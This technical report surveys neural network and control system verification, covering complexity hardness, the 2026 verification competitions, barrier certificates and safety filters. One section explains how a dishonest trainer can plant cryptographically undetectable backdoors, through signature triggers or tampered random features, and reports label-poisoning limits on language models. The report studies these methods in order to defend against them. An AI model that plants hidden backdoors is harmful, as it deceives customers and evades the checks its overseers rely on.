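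Better algorithms can often avoid checking every state. But reachability for systems described by n bits and a quickly computable rule is PSPACE-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Noise can reduce these figures considerably. If disturbances of about one millionth make all but the first 20 bits of each number irrelevant, four numbers have 2⁸⁰ distinguishable states, and the same computer could check them in two weeks. A grid that allows for stretching would be somewhat larger. With ten numbers, the same precision gives 2²⁰⁰ states, and the search would take about 5 · 10³⁴ years.

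The finite-memory reply also covers only the digital part of a system. A Turing machine's controller is finite too, and its unlimited memory is on the tape. A robot could likewise store information in the positions of objects around it. To extend the reply to the robot's surroundings, an engineer must also argue that they can hold only limited information, again assuming a bounded space and a minimum level of noise.

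## Are trained networks hard instances?

Verifiers can now settle most questions about small trained networks within minutes, even though verification is NP-complete. In the 2026 edition of the field's main competition, the best tool solved 94 per cent of the instances in the main track. This is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern the worst network in a class. It doesn't show that trained networks are easy to verify in general, because the competition's networks are small, people selected the instances, and a dishonest trainer can build a network whose flaw no fast test detects.

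### Worst cases, averages and noise

The simplex method is the standard example of an algorithm that is very slow in the worst case but works well in practice. It solves linear programs by moving from vertex to vertex of the region of allowed solutions, improving the objective. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed linear programs with n variables on which a common version of the method visits all 2^n vertices, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 variables. Yet on the linear programs that companies solve, the method usually needs only a few steps per constraint.

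Average-case complexity measures the mean running time over random instances, but these may not be typical of the instances people need to solve. For example, a linear program with random coefficients is very different from one used to schedule an airline's flights. A typical trained network is even harder to define, because its weights depend on the data, the architecture and the training method in ways that nobody can describe mathematically.

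Smoothed complexity lies between these two measures. An adversary picks an instance, random noise slightly changes each of its numbers, and one averages the running time over the noise only. Suppose an algorithm takes one second unless two of its input numbers are exactly equal, when it takes a thousand years. Its worst case is a thousand years, but its smoothed running time is about one second, because noise almost never leaves two numbers exactly equal. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2004 that a version of the simplex method for linear programming has polynomial smoothed complexity.

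### Hard networks that survive noise

If hard networks were as fragile as hard linear programs, the randomness in training might be enough to avoid them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that some hard networks are not fragile. In the paper's model, an adversary chooses a ReLU network with weights between −1 and 1. Every weight and bias then receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005. The noisy weights are then rounded and fixed, and the verifier knows their values.

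Soltanalian shows that if a sound and complete verifier had polynomial expected running time on these noisy networks, whichever network the adversary started from, then NP would be contained in BPP. BPP is the class of decision problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time, with a probability of at least 2/3 of answering correctly on every instance. Repeating the algorithm and taking the majority answer can make the probability of error arbitrarily small, so problems in BPP count as efficiently solvable. Few complexity theorists believe that 3-SAT is in BPP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each hidden unit has at most three inputs.

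The earlier clause-counting network would not be enough for this proof, because its highest outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas may differ by only 1, however long the formula is. A longer formula needs more weights, all of them noisy, so the combined effect of the noise can eventually exceed this gap.

Soltanalian therefore starts from a stronger theorem by Johan Håstad, which shows that it is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every choice of truth values leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. The new network uses four ReLU units per clause, and its highest output is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest possible number of false clauses. With 600 clauses, the highest output is 200 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 180 if every choice of truth values leaves at least 60 clauses false. If outputs above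 190 count as unsafe, the highest output is at least 10 away from that threshold in both cases.

To bound the effect of the noise, Soltanalian multiplies the change in each weight by the greatest influence that weight can have on the output, and adds up the results. This total averages about 5.4 for 600 clauses, where the margin is 10, and about 54 for 6,000 clauses, where the margin is about 100. Both grow at the same rate, so the average total stays below the margin. The total also rarely strays far from its average, because it is a sum of thousands of independent errors. The probability that the noise changes the right answer is below e^(−m/8), which is less than 10⁻³² for m = 600 clauses.

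A fast verifier for noisy networks would thus yield a fast randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm would build the network, add the noise and run the verifier with a time limit. It could fail if the noise changed the answer or the verifier ran out of time, but both are rare enough to keep the total error probability below 1/3.

The proof works only for σ up to about 0.0009, because beyond that Soltanalian's bound on the effect of the noise is larger than the margin. More importantly, the adversary still chooses the starting network, and the perturbed network stays close to one that encodes a logical formula. Soltanalian writes that the theorem "does not claim that typical trained networks are usually hard". It rules out only the explanation that verifiers succeed because small random changes make every hard network easy. Training may still avoid hard networks for some other reason.

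### Trainers who hide a backdoor

A dishonest trainer has a reason to seek out hard instances. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network for a customer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone can check the signature. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if it does, gives the output the trainer wants. A customer could test the model on billions of inputs without finding a valid signature, but someone who reads the weights might notice the part that checks for one.

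Another construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to random-feature models, in which the first layer has random weights and training adjusts only what comes after it. The trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but tampers with the random numbers so that they conceal a secret while still looking random.

Cryptographic hardness is much more useful to an attacker than NP-hardness. If a problem is NP-hard, then unless P equals NP, every fast algorithm fails on some networks, but those networks could be so rare that they never come up in practice. A cryptographic theorem gives a procedure for generating networks on which no efficient test does much better than guessing. This is an average-case result over a distribution the attacker chooses.

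This also limits sound verifiers. Suppose the honest version of a random-feature model gives the same answer throughout a small box around an input, while the backdoored version has a trigger inside the box. A sound and efficient verifier must never certify the backdoored version. If it often certified the honest one, it would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. It must therefore fail to certify nearly all the honest models as well. A customer can prevent this particular attack by supplying the random numbers, because the trainer has nothing else to tamper with.

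Later work has examined which kinds of access let an attacker plant a hidden backdoor. A 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues, cited in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), writes a backdoor directly into the weights. In 2025 Christiano and colleagues showed that an attacker who chooses the model's function directly can create backdoors that no defender can counter. Kaneko proves that an attacker who controls only the labels of some training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy.

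When an attack relies on training to teach the model which inputs are triggers, the training procedure is itself a way to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. A defender with equally many examples can run the same procedure, so if the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to install.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. When learning the rule required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

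Kaneko's theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggers, which a real defender may lack. The theorem is also about learning the trigger rule rather than verifying the network, and a network that learns its task easily from examples can still be hard to verify.

### The 2026 verification competition

Most engineers train their own networks and do not want to deceive themselves, so how well verifiers perform on ordinary trained networks matters more to them. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the largest comparison. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The organisers ran 13 tools on rented machines of similar cost.

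A tool earned 10 points for a correct answer and none for leaving a question unanswered. It lost 150 points for a wrong answer, which discouraged guessing. A tool that reported a violation also had to supply an input that demonstrated it. The best tool on each benchmark received a score of 100, so that large benchmarks did not dominate the total.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. It computes bounds on the network's output and, if these are inconclusive, splits the problem into cases. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

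| Benchmark | What the networks do | Instances | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | advise aircraft on avoiding collisions | 186 | 100% |
| cersyve | certify the safety of control systems | 12 | 100% |
| Collins RUL | predict the remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 100% |
| Dist Shift | recognise distorted digits | 72 | 100% |
| LinearizeNN | steer a taxiing aircraft | 60 | 100% |
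| LSNC | stabilise a drone | 80 | 100% |
| MalBeWare | classify malware | 150 | 100% |
| NN4Sys | assist databases and video streaming | 194 | 100% |
| ReLUSplitter | various, in versions made harder to verify | 120 | 100% |
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 1,080 | 100% |
| SAT ReLU | encode 3-SAT formulas | 100 | 100% |
| TLL Verify Bench | compute two-level lattice functions | 32 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | classify images | 18 | 100% |
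| MetaRoom | recognise objects from a moving camera | 100 | 99.0% |
| ML4ACOPF | predict power flows in electricity grids | 69 | 98.6% |
| SoundnessBench | test verifiers with hidden counterexamples | 60 | 98.3% |
| cGAN | generate images of vehicles | 21 | 95.2% |
| YOLO | detect objects | 72 | 91.7% |
| TinyImageNet | classify images | 200 | 88.5% |
| CORA | classify images | 180 | 84.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | classify images | 200 | 80.0% |
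| Traffic signs | recognise traffic signs | 45 | 80.0% |
| Challenging Certified Training | classify images | 60 | 63.3% |
| ViT | classify images with transformers | 200 | 61.5% |

The same tool also solved all 245 instances in six benchmarks outside the main track. One of these benchmarks tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotone, a question that is coNP-complete in general. All 50 of its instances had counterexamples, and four tools found one for every instance.

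Many instances need little or no search through cases. A deliberately minimal tool called SuperSimple looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds once without splitting the problem into cases. It solved 1,551 instances in the main track, or 46 per cent, although the organisers judged another 14 of its results incorrect.

Verification has improved greatly on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, each of which has 300 units, five inputs and five outputs. When their designers first verified the benchmark's ten properties, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools solved all 186 instances with a time limit of 116 seconds, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. Most of the tools now run on graphics processors, so part of the improvement comes from hardware rather than better algorithms.

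Even the networks built from 3-SAT formulas were easy for the leading tools. Edoardo Manino randomly generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables, and encoded each as a network. Four tools solved them all. Trying every assignment of truth values to 100 variables would take about 10³⁰ attempts, so these tools clearly avoid brute force. However, formulas of this size are also easy for modern 3-SAT solvers, and the NP-hardness theorem concerns what happens as the formulas grow.

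The 12 cersyve instances are closest to the safety problem for control systems. Each network combines a learned certificate with a system's dynamics and its controller. The systems have two to six state variables. The verifier must check the certificate's conditions throughout a bounded state space, not just near a few examples. Checking these conditions replaces a question about all future time with one about a single pass through the network. Three tools solved every instance, proving six certificates correct and finding violations in the other six.

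A small network can be harder to verify than a much larger one. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. The two vision transformers in the ViT benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and the same tool solved only 123 of 200 instances. Some of the VGGNet16 properties change a single pixel, which probably leaves most units unable to switch on or off. The transformer properties allow small changes to every pixel, and the transformers' attention layers are harder to bound than ReLU units because they multiply varying quantities together.

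Difficulty also depends on how a function is written as a network. ReLUSplitter rewrites a network to have more unstable units while computing the same function. SuperSimple solved 43 per cent of the instances in the ReLUSplitter benchmark, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

### How proposers select the instances

Benchmark proposers often filter out easy instances, so these percentages are not estimates of how many trained networks are easy to verify. For the ViT benchmark, they removed images for which an attack found a counterexample or a simple bound proved safety. Most of the remaining instances are probably safe but hard to prove safe.

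Such filtering also makes wrong answers harder to spot. The tool ACT reported that all 200 ViT instances were safe, while the next best tool could prove only 123. Ladner and colleagues warn that because the benchmark has few or no counterexamples, a faulty verifier could report "safe" every time without anyone noticing. They also counted ten of ACT's results on other benchmarks as incorrect. ACT's perfect score is therefore weak evidence that these transformers are easy to verify.

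The Challenging Certified Training benchmark shows how much the choice of instances can change a verifier's success rate. Konstantin Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 instances from six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It finished 95 per cent of them and timed out on the other 5 per cent. Kaulen then chose 60 instances for the competition, of which 18 (30 per cent) had timed out and another 18 had needed between 100 and 1,000 seconds. In the competition, the same verifier solved 63 per cent of the 60.

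Other choices make the benchmarks easier. The ViT benchmark uses few layers and replaces one of the usual components of a transformer with a simpler one. The NN4Sys team merged a tree of networks into a single larger network because verifiers could not handle switching between the networks. The tools' developers also vote on which benchmarks enter the main track.

An overall percentage can also hide a lopsided result. In the traffic-sign benchmark, where nearly all the weights are 1 or −1, α,β-CROWN found violations in 36 of the 45 instances, but no tool proved any of the other nine safe.

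### Closed loops over short times

Verifying a neural network controller in a closed loop is harder than verifying a single pass through the network, because the verifier must also track the system's motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a friendly competition in which four tools attempted 12 closed-loop benchmarks. The controllers have at most about a thousand units and five hidden layers. In the table, "proved" means at least one tool proved the required property for the whole set of starting states.

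| System | State variables | Time covered | Control steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 50 | proved |
| Cart with a rotating arm | 4 | 5 to 20 s | 10 to 20 | proved |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 10 s | 50 | proved |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the last advisory | 10 s | 10 | proved for some climb rates, violated for others |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 20 | proved |
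| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.4 to 1 s | 20 | proved for one controller, violated by the other |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | 20 | violated |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 30 | proved |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 50 | proved |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s | 30 | proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | 40 | unsolved |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 500 | proved only for a smaller starting set |

Every benchmark has a fixed time limit, so the undecidability of loops that run forever does not explain the failures. The tools compute sets that contain all the reachable states and usually some unreachable ones, which can produce still more in the next step of the calculation. For the docking spacecraft, simulations look stable, but the set computed by the tool CORA grows far too large. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the benchmark's difficulty to its nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends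 on the distance to the target. That cannot be the whole explanation, because CORA's set grows too large regardless of the safety condition.

The cart-pole problem is difficult because its controller acts 50 times a second. CORA succeeded only after shrinking the range of each of the four starting variables to 40 per cent of its original width, which leaves less than 3 per cent of the original volume.

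Results can also differ greatly between tools. CORA verified the quadrotor in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could verify it only for a starting box 100 times narrower in each of six directions.

The set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025, although JuliaReach has become faster. It now verifies one double-pendulum controller in 14 minutes instead of 40.

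Sensors with many readings also make verification harder. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to verify a small racing car that steered using LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. Their tool could handle about 40 beams, while a typical scan has 1,081. Each beam may hit one of several walls, so extra beams multiply the cases to check. The tool spent only about a tenth of its time on the network and most of the rest on the model of the car and its surroundings, so a faster network verifier alone would have helped little. The controllers in the 2026 competition still have no more than 12 inputs.

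### Training networks to be easy to verify

Engineers can also change the instance instead of improving the verifier. The robot navigation benchmark has two controllers with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 64 units each. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning. For the other, the trainers represented uncertainty about each state as a set and used the whole set, rather than a single point, to adjust the weights.

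| Tool | Standard controller | Controller trained on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s | 22.5 s |
| JuliaReach | not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 32.6 s |

Training on sets made verification about 180 times faster for CORA and six times faster for CROWN-Reach. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. A set-trained controller responds less sharply to small changes in the state, so the computed sets grow more slowly. Ivanov and colleagues similarly penalised large steering commands during training in 2019 to get smoother controllers.

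The hardness theorems apply to verifiers that must work for every network, including the hardest to verify. An engineer needs only one network that performs its task and is easy to verify, and the theorems do not rule out finding one for a particular task.

Training for robustness can reduce accuracy, however. Ladner and colleagues report that an image classifier trained to be provably robust to changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value classified 83.5 per cent of the test images correctly. The verifier proved it correct and robust on 66.0 per cent and timed out on 6.6 per cent. For a network with the same basic design but trained for changes of up to 8/255, the verifier timed out on only 1.3 per cent, but accuracy was 57.2 per cent and the proven share was 35.5 per cent.

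Special training does not remove the computational problem either. Widening the first of these networks raised its accuracy to 85.4 per cent but more than doubled the timeouts, to 14.3 per cent, and the share of images proved robust fell to 60.3 per cent. If the wider network is robust on all the images that timed out, its true share of robust images is about 74.6 per cent, higher than the narrower network could reach. Because verification is too slow to settle these cases, engineers cannot tell which network is more robust and choose the better one.

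### The distance to general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models are far larger than any network in these competitions. The language models in Kaneko's experiments, which are small by current standards, have at least 50 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and roughly 100,000 times as many as the vision transformers. The leading companies do not publish the sizes of their newest models, but Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, more than 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and more than 10 million times as many as the transformers.

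In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier that takes 30 numbers as input and has about 4,000 parameters. A proof about the classifier covers a box of such numbers, but it does not guarantee that every sentence with the same meaning falls inside that box.

Memory limits verifiers before they begin to search through cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard tools must fit both the weights and the coefficients of their bounds on one graphics processor. In their test, a network with one very wide hidden layer had about 4 gigabytes of weights, but computing its bounds for a batch of inputs took almost 27 gigabytes. Storing a trillion weights at two bytes each would take 2,000 gigabytes,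 while the graphics processors in VNN-COMP had at most 24 gigabytes of memory.

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried dividing the work between two processors. One method halved peak memory but made the bounds much looser for deeper networks. Another reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent and left the bounds unchanged. Dividing the weights helped less when the tool also had to split the problem into cases, because most of the memory then went to the adjustable numbers it keeps for each unit to tighten the bounds.

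## Ways to certify despite the hardness results, and what each gives up

When safety is undecidable for a class of systems, no verifier can have all three of these properties: it always stops, it never gives a wrong answer, and it never returns "unknown". A verifier with all three would decide safety for the class. Every method of certifying such systems therefore lacks at least one of these properties or solves an easier problem.

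A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer. Most practical methods keep soundness, because a false "safe" can lead to deaths, whereas an "unknown" causes delay. Ladner and colleagues describe scoring rules that reflect the same priority.

| Method | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Exact search, such as the fixed-point iteration | it may never stop |
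| Over-approximation of the reachable states | it may answer "unknown" for a safe system |
| Search for a certificate | it may find none for a safe system |
| A fixed number of steps | it proves nothing about later steps |
| A restricted class of models | some systems do not fit the class |
| A run-time safety filter | it needs a fallback and may stop the system from finishing its task |
| Testing and statistical calibration | it accepts some unsafe cases |

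### Sets that contain too much

An over-approximation is a set that contains every reachable state and possibly others. If it avoids the unsafe set, so does the system. To compute one, a verifier encloses the current states in a simple shape, such as a box, applies the dynamics to the whole shape, and encloses the result in a new one.

Suppose a point in the plane rotates by 45 degrees around the origin at each step. It starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and states with x ≥ 3 are unsafe. The system is safe because the point never gets farther from the origin than the square's corners, which are √2, or about 1.41, away. After one step, the square stands on a corner, and the smallest upright box around it includes extra space in the box's corners. If the box replaces the square, the next step rotates that extra space too.

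| Step | Largest x the point can reach | Largest x in the computed box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

At step 4 the box overlaps the unsafe set, which is a false alarm. The verifier can only return "unknown", because it cannot determine whether the overlap contains any reachable states.

Splitting the starting square into smaller squares and following each one separately delays the false alarm. With 4 squares it comes at step 5, with 16 at step 7, and with 64 at step 9, so delaying it by two more steps takes four times as much work. With n variables, halving every side produces 2^n times as many boxes.

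A neural controller adds another source of error. Suppose the next state is x + u and the controller's output is u = −x/2, so each step halves the state. If x starts between −1 and 1, u is between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that records only this range for u also includes combinations that never occur, such as x = 1 with u = 0.5. Its bound on |x| grows from 1 to 1.5, then 2.25 and 3.375, although the real states shrink towards zero.

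*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by enclosing the network between two linear functions of its input that are valid on the current set. If the functions are −x/2 − 0.1 and −x/2 + 0.1, the computed endpoints are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, approaching 0.2. Combined with splitting, the method produced a fifth of the excess size of the best earlier method in 1/150 of the time. It also handled a system with 270 state variables.

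These calculations usually cover a fixed number of steps, but sometimes they prove safety for all time. In the last example, every state between −1 and 1 moves to a state between −0.6 and 0.6, so the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant and there is no need to calculate further steps.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function is a certificate that assigns a number B(x) to each state so that the states with B(x) ≤ 0 form an invariant set. Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, give the standard conditions for a discrete-time system x(k+1) = f(x(k)):

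1. B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state.
2. B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state.
3. B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state with B(x) ≤ 0.

These conditions imply safety by induction. Every trajectory starts with B ≤ 0 by the first condition, and if B ≤ 0 at one step, the third condition gives B ≤ 0 at the next. B therefore never rises above zero, so by the second condition the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

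For the turning point, B = x² + y² − 2 works. In the starting square, x² and y² are at most 1, so B ≤ 0. Where x ≥ 3, B is at least 7. Turning does not change the distance from the origin, so B stays constant and the point never reaches x ≥ 3. This proves safety for all time, whereas the boxes failed after four steps.

Checking a proposed B involves only a single step, because the conditions involve only x and f(x), and induction covers all later steps. If f and B are polynomials, Tarski and Seidenberg's algorithm can check the conditions. If they are ReLU networks, the check is a single-pass verification problem, as in the competition's cersyve instances. Such checks are decidable but can still be coNP-hard, as they are for polytopes.

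The remaining difficulty is finding B. For many of the classes discussed earlier, no program can confirm every safe system, so some safe systems in those classes have no checkable certificate.

### Learning a barrier function and repairing it

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a way to find certificates by guessing and checking. A learner trains a neural network to satisfy a certificate's conditions at sample states. A verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, the learner adds this counterexample to the training data and retrains the network. The learner can use any heuristic, because soundness depends only on the verifier.

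Wooding and colleagues tried this on a system with two variables whose dynamics contain exponentials and squared sines. They trained a network with four hidden units on 1,000 sample states. The verifier dReal, which uses the tolerance δ described earlier, found a counterexample. They added 20 points near it and retrained the network, and dReal found no counterexample to the second candidate.

They had relaxed the standard conditions to make the search easier. B could rise by up to 0.1 in one step, as long as it was no higher after two steps than before them. Unsafe states had to have B > 0.1. A trajectory that starts with B ≤ 0 then has B ≤ 0 at every second step and at most 0.1 in between, so it stays safe.

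The final function violates the standard conditions, which Wooding and colleagues take as evidence that they needed the relaxed ones. But the standard third condition is stricter than the safety proof requires, since B(f(x)) ≤ 0 would be enough. At the counterexample they report, B rises slightly but stays near −0.2, well below 0, so the example doesn't show that a proof with one-step conditions would fail.

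The proof is also incomplete. dReal checked only states whose coordinates lie between −2 and 2, and the safety theorem applies only if trajectories stay there. The trajectory from the middle of the starting region leaves this square after about 26 steps. Both its coordinates keep growing from then on, so it never enters the unsafe set after leaving, but the barrier function does not prove this.

The loop of guessing and checking may never end, and Wooding and colleagues let the user stop it. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a second problem, which is that its verification time grows exponentially with the number of state variables. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes compressing the trained network before verifying it to reduce the computation. Abate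 mentions the more drastic option of replacing the verifier with a statistical guarantee based on the training samples. This scales better, but the certificate then has a small probability of being wrong.

### Systems with no certificate of the chosen form

A search for certificates usually covers only functions of a particular form, and a safe system may have no certificate of that form. For example, no linear function B is a certificate for the rotating point, because the states where B is at most zero form a half-plane, and the rotation moves some points of that half-plane outside it.

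More flexible forms can fail too. The best-known example concerns stability, which means that trajectories converge to an equilibrium and stay close to it if they start close to it. The usual certificate for stability is a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every trajectory. Stable linear systems always have a quadratic one. In 2011 Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo showed that the following system is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree:

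ẋ = −x + xy, ẏ = −y.

The function log(1 + x²) + y² proves that the system is stable. A polynomial V cannot, because x can grow exponentially with the size of the starting point before it shrinks. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the exact solution, which shows that the trajectory starting at (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1) at time ln k. For k = 10, x grows from 10 to about 8,100 before it shrinks to zero.

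Since V must decrease, it has to be smaller at (e^(k−1), 1) than at (k, k). But V(k, k) grows no faster than a power of k, while V(e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially, so this is impossible for large k. (If V(x, 1) does not depend on x, the same argument works from (k, ck) for some other constant c.) The 2018 paper proves that ratios of polynomials fail as well.

The trouble in this example comes from fast growth far from the equilibrium. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a theorem by Matthew Peet that guarantees a polynomial Lyapunov function on a bounded region if the dynamics are polynomial and trajectories converge exponentially fast. With slower convergence, one may not exist even on a small region. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field* (2026) presents a stable system of two cubic equations that has no analytic Lyapunov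 function (one given locally by a power series) of the usual kind near the equilibrium.

### A fixed number of steps

Limiting the number of steps makes reachability decidable for iterated ReLU networks, but a safety proof then covers only those steps. An engineer can extend the proof indefinitely by also showing that the system always ends those steps in one of its permitted starting states.

For a learned model, the number of steps also determines how much data a statistical guarantee requires. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) plans robot movements from camera images using a learned model of the dynamics. It estimates how large the model's errors can be by applying conformal prediction to recorded transitions. If a new error comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones, a bound set near the largest recorded errors holds with a known probability.

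The total probability of failure over T steps is at most δ if the probability at each step is at most δ/T. For δ = 0.05 and T = 50, the limit is 0.001 per step, which requires at least 999 recorded transitions. Ten times as many steps would require about ten times as much data. With no limit on the number of steps, the probability allowed at each step would be zero, and no finite amount of data would be enough.

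In one task, two simulated robot arms moved a rope around an obstacle. Nath and colleagues' planner avoided the obstacle in all 35 trials and reached the goal in 31. Without the safety constraints, it reached the goal every time but avoided the obstacle in only 19 trials. The theorem behind the planner assumes that deviations from the plan follow a linear approximation of the learned model, so a complete guarantee would also have to bound that approximation's error.

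### Dynamics that forget

Engineers can also choose dynamics from a class in which safety is decidable, such as the initialized rectangular automata described earlier. Another option is contracting dynamics, which bring any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor at every step.

If the contraction factor is 1/2, two trajectories that start 8 units apart are within 0.01 of each other after ten steps. All trajectories approach a single resting state. If every state within a distance r of the resting state is safe, an engineer can establish safety for all future time by checking only the fixed number of steps before all trajectories are within r, because contraction keeps them there afterwards. This argument does not work if the resting state lies exactly on the boundary of the unsafe set.

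Contraction also rules out the Turing-machine networks described earlier, which have to magnify small differences to read their tapes.

The limitation of a contracting system is that the effect of its starting state dies out. The system therefore cannot count or have two resting positions, as a light switch does. A robot that has to store which of two rooms to clean needs at least one variable that does not contract.

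### Checking one trajectory at a time

A safety filter checks a planner's proposed actions while the system is running. For each action, it predicts what would happen if the system took it and then switched to a fixed backup policy. If the backup would still bring the system to rest safely, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise it applies the backup immediately.

For the braking cart from the start of the report, for example, the backup is full braking at 2 m/s². The cart is 9 metres from the wall, moving at 4 m/s, and the planner proposes keeping this speed for one second. The cart would then be 5 metres from the wall and need 4 metres to stop, so the filter accepts. If the planner then proposes the same action again, the cart would end up 1 metre from the wall and still need 4 metres to stop, so the filter rejects the action and brakes. The cart stops 1 metre from the wall.

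The filter examines only the trajectory that follows the proposed action, so it requires no proof about the planner, which can be a neural network of any size. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, spell out what an engineer must establish in advance:

- The backup ends in a set of safe states and never leaves it. For the cart, these are the states in which it stands still in front of the wall.
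- The system starts in a state from which the backup succeeds.
- The filter predicts the next states correctly.

Under these conditions the system stays safe forever. After a refusal, the rest of the backup trajectory is still available, and the system can extend it by one step because the final set is invariant. The engineer therefore needs an invariant set, but it can be much smaller and simpler than the maximal safe set.

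A filter does not guarantee that the system will complete its task. The cart may stop in front of the wall and stay there. A filter with a limited backup also rejects more actions than necessary. For example, if a car's only backup is braking, the filter must reject actions that would be safe if the backup also included swerving. Some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, cannot stop and need a different kind of backup.

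### A filter that relies on a learned world model

A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how a robot's surroundings will change. Many compress each camera image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and predict from that. Mootz and colleagues tested filters of this kind in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steered a ball towards a goal. A randomly placed block was visible only in the images. The backup was to brake.

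The filter gives each proposed action a danger score and refuses the action if its score reaches a threshold. Mootz and colleagues set the threshold at the 11th-lowest score among 598 recorded unsafe actions, so that the probability of the filter accepting a new unsafe action would be at most 2 per cent.

They compared a filter that used the planner's own latent, one that had a separate encoder trained only to predict danger, and one that was given the block's exact position.

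| Filter | Goals reached | Episodes ending in wall contact | Episodes ending in block contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| exact state | 74% | 3% | 0% |
| planner's latent | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 1% |

(The first column covers the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable, and the other two cover all 150.)

The filter on the planner's latent was cautious because the latent contained almost no information about the block, so the filter could not tell safe actions near the block from unsafe ones. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave both scenes the same decision in every pair, while the filter with the separate encoder got 86 per cent of the pairs right.

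The 2 per cent guarantee is much weaker than a proof of safety. It covers a single step, and an episode can have 60. Adding 2 per cent for each step gives a bound of 120 per cent, which guarantees nothing about the episode as a whole. The guarantee is also an average over all unsafe actions. The filter on the planner's latent accepted only 1.8 per cent of them, but 15.3 per cent of those that were unsafe because of the block. The recorded actions were also random, and a planner's proposals may be unsafe in different ways. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to such proposals for future work.

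### How much margin a wrong model requires

Certificates for learned dynamics prove something about the model, and the real system may behave differently. Let f be the true dynamics and g the learned model, and suppose the model's one-step error is at most ε, so that f(x) and g(x) are never more than ε apart for any state with B(x) ≤ 0. Suppose also that B changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then

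B(f(x)) ≤ B(g(x)) + Lε.

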